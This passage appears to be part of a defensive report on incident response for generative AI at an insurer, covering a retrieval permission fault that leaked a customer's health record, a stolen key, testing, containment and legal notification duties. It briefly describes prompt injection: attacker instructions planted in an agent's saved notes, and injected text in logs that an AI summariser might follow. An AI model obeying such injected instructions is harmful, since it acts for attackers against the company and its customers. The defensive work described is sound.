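On Tuesday the team repairs and tests the permission check. The team then turns retrieval back on for a small share of customers, and later for everyone, while still checking each retrieval against the permissions.

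The response would be harder if the details had come from the model's training, because there would be no retrieval to turn off and no database row to delete. Since the insurer rents its model, it could only filter the details from answers, switch models and report the problem to the provider. Microsoft warns against relying permanently on lists of blocked text, because attackers adapt to them. Switching to an older version of the model might not help, because it could have memorised the same text. The provider would have to remove the text from the model's parameters, and current unlearning methods are hard to verify.

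### Why repeating the question proves little

An engineer investigating ordinary software can often reproduce a fault by repeating the input that caused it, then use the same input to check the repair. A model's answers to the same input vary, so this test can give a false result.

Suppose the model discloses the stranger's injury in one of every five answers to the customer's question. The chance that ten repetitions all look harmless is

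0.8^10 ≈ 11%

An investigator who stopped there could wrongly conclude that the customer had made up her story. The saved response is the main evidence, because even a successful replay would show only that the model can disclose the record, not what the customer received.

The same problem affects tests of a repair. If 300 repetitions produce no disclosure, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, since a model with a 1% rate would pass that test only about 5% of the time. The rate may still be above zero, and an updated model or a differently worded question could change it. Microsoft therefore recommends watch periods, in which a company keeps testing and monitoring under varied conditions after each stage of the repair.

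The insurer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the permission check instead of the model's answer. With the same permissions and the same file, that test should give the same result every time. This approach does not work if the model memorised the record or followed an injected instruction, because the fault is then in the model's behaviour.

### Containment that destroys evidence

Microsoft advises starting containment before investigation, then running the two in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends taking forensic copies before containment. The recommendations conflict if copying takes an hour while the assistant is still disclosing records.

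Responders can mostly avoid the conflict between stopping the harm and preserving the data by starting with a step that stops the harm but leaves the data unchanged. They can then copy the data before taking any step that alters or deletes it.

| Step | Evidence it can destroy | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate a key | Usually none | Everything that uses the key |
| Block all models in an account | Usually none | Every AI feature in the account |
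| Turn off retrieval of claim files | Usually none | Answers about customers' own claims |
| Rebuild the document index | The faulty permissions | Searches, until the rebuild finishes |
| Clear memory or conversation history | A planted instruction or the disclosed text | Customers' saved conversations |
| Switch to another model version | The ability to test the old version, if the provider retires it | Possibly nothing, though answers may change |

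The Coalition's list of containment steps includes resetting a model's memory and purging conversation history. Both can be necessary, for example if an attacker's instruction has got into an agent's saved notes and would affect its next task. But a responder who clears the notes without copying them first may never learn how the attack worked.

The last column matters because a containment step can do more harm than the incident. For a model compromised through its supply chain, OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) recommends checking whether critical business processes use the model's output before taking the model offline. The same caution applies here, because if the insurer's emergency claims line depends on the same account as the chatbot, blocking every model could delay help to someone with a flooded house. The insurer could avoid that risk by giving the two services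 separate accounts in advance.

Investigators can also damage their own work by using AI to read the evidence. A log of an injection attack contains the attacker's instructions, and an AI tool that summarises the log might follow them. The Coalition recommends running such tools in an isolated environment. They should also have no access to private data and no way to send text out.

### What the published guidance covers

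*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a good list of what a company's written procedures should cover, including finding affected sessions, revoking leaked credentials, quarantining poisoned documents, deleting unsafe memories and notifying users. It also calls for standard formats for recording evidence. The main published guides each cover part of this list, but none fully covers both of the insurer's cases.

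The Coalition's framework has the most detail on evidence. It also includes six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step plans that security software can partly automate. They cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two attacks on agents' memory, poisoned document stores and the theft of cloud credentials through a flaw in a server. The last is the closest to the insurer's first case, but none of the six is dedicated to cost abuse, model extraction or an honest question that retrieves the wrong customer's file.

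A dedicated plan can match the response to the source of the problem, as the prompt injection playbook does. It calls for suspending the user's session if a user typed the malicious text, filtering or removing the document if the text came from a retrieved document, and taking the agent offline if the text was in the agent's own configuration. A cost-abuse playbook could branch in the same way, since a stolen key, a padded tool result and a scheduling error each need a different first step.

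OWASP divides its event-specific advice into attacks on AI systems, on their supply chains and on outside model providers. It covers model extraction briefly, advising companies to slow or suspend accounts that send unusual numbers of queries. It recommends that customers of a compromised provider revoke their keys, contact the provider's security team and request a report on the cause. These steps also suit a customer whose key has been stolen. Much of the advice on recovery, such as retraining or hardening the model, is of little use to a company that rents one.

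OWASP also gives example time limits for a critical incident of 15 minutes to contain it, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore the service. The engineer in the first case took 20 minutes to stop the requests after declaring the incident. The extra five minutes cost $150, far less than the 80 minutes before she read the alert. A small company might therefore gain more from an alert that reliably wakes somebody than from a faster procedure afterwards.

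AWS's method is the best fit for a stolen cloud key. It organises the investigation under seven headings: access, infrastructure changes, AI changes, data store changes, invocation (the use of the models), private data and agency (what the application can do on its own). The headings work well as a checklist of what a thief may have touched, but none covers spending, so the engineer would need a separate plan to stop the charges.

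Microsoft's method is the most useful for timing. In the first hour, responders block the known problem. Over the next day, they look for related cases and widen the block, using automation because people cannot read thousands of answers quickly enough. They then repair the cause, which can take weeks. Microsoft wrote the method largely for harmful content, but the insurer's second case follows almost the same order.

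Microsoft also advises against judging severity only by the number of records. A company that did so would respond first to a thousand answers that each disclose a policy number, even though a single answer that tells a man's employer he has HIV can do more harm.

Experts outside these organisations also want better plans. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 specialists in industry, government and other fields. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The specialists apparently see them as an inexpensive improvement more than a decisive one. The sample is small, and some authors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations.

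### A framework with an evaluation

Tuscano and Pagna Disso published a more formal framework, GenAI-IRF, in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy* in 2026. It sorts incidents into six recurring types and connects them to a playbook based on existing security standards. The problems it addresses include model manipulation, data theft, the spread of misinformation and prompts that give an attacker extra privileges.

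Unlike the other guides' publishers, Tuscano and Pagna Disso report an evaluation. They used simulated incidents and reviews by AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies. The reviewers' agreement, presumably about how to classify incidents, had a κ (kappa) of 0.88. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

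If all six incident types were equally common, two people choosing at random would agree one time in six, and a κ of 0.88 would mean that reviewers agreed about 90% of the time. This high agreement matters because responders who classify an incident differently may follow different plans. But people can agree on a type and still respond badly, and real incidents are often less clear than prepared ones.

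The practitioners also gave the framework 86.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey on which an average product scores about 68. They found it easy to use, but the survey did not measure whether it would have helped them contain a real theft.

Tuscano and Pagna Disso's most relevant result is that resolution times improved compared with baseline procedures. How much that means depends on the baseline. A team with a new playbook should easily beat one with no plan for AI incidents, but beating an experienced team with a good general plan would be more impressive. A simulation also leaves out much of what delays a real response, such as missing logs, an unresponsive provider, and a manager who refuses to let anyone turn off the assistant. The evaluation is a reason to try the framework, but weak evidence that GenAI-IRF would outperform the Coalition's or Microsoft's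 methods in a real incident.

### Who has to be told

Disclosing the record probably triggers a legal duty to notify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security, accidental or deliberate, that leads to outcomes such as the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A company generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to tell the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. *AI Incident Response*, a guide by the security vendor PurpleSec, includes this deadline among the duties in an AI incident.

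If the insurer counts from when its support desk passed on the complaint, it has until 10:15 on Thursday to notify the regulator. The 72 hours include nights and weekends. The insurer can report before it finishes investigating, because the GDPR allows it to send details in stages. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, it also has to tell them without undue delay. A description of someone's injury is health data, so the insurer should expect to tell the people whose records it disclosed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. A company that plans for 72 hours would meet either deadline.

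American law is less uniform. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that all 50 states have breach notification laws, and that separate federal rules cover health information, financial privacy and critical infrastructure. State laws usually apply only to listed kinds of information, such as a name with a Social Security number. The same disclosure could therefore require notice in one state but not another. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, would normally cover a health insurer but not a home insurer.

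Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Jones Walker gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity.

The start date of this duty is less clear. The Commission originally gave August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

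The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that duties the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. Article 73 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part, so the duty may have little practical effect before December 2027. This is an inference from the Act's structure, so a company whose system might be high-risk should get legal advice. An assistant that answers questions about home insurance is unlikely to be high-risk on either date.

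Article 73 can also restrict the investigation. Under paragraph 6, a provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. Standard Intelligence's *Incident response* describes this as a duty to preserve evidence before any alteration, which is broader than the article's wording.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that Article 55 also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That duty would fall on the company that supplies the insurer's model, not on the insurer.

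| Rule | Stolen key, with charges only | Customer's record shown to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No | Usually, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Unlikely | Only for a high-risk system and a serious incident |
| US state breach laws | Usually not | Depends on the state and the type of information |
| HIPAA | No | Only if the law covers the company and the information |
| EU rules for essential services (NIS2) and finance (DORA) | Possibly, if the incident disrupts important services | Possibly, depending on the effect on services and data |

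The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that companies under NIS2 or DORA may already have to report AI incidents that affect essential services, critical processes or computer systems. Under DORA, which covers insurers, the size of a loss is one criterion for a major incident but is not enough by itself.

A large bill alone may not trigger a duty to notify under breach laws, which mainly protect people who would not otherwise know that somebody had seen their information. When a thief only runs models on a company's account, the victim is the company, which already knows. The company may still have to report the incident under a contract or an insurance policy, and a listed company may have to tell investors about a very large loss.

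The insurer cannot assume that its first case involved only a bill, because the stolen key could also read claim files. If the access records show that the thief opened none, there may be nothing to report. If the insurer learns from the records at 11:00 on Saturday that the thief copied 400 files, it has a personal data breach and, under the GDPR, until 11:00 on Tuesday to report it. Without access records, the insurer cannot rule out a breach and may have to notify customers whose files the thief never opened.
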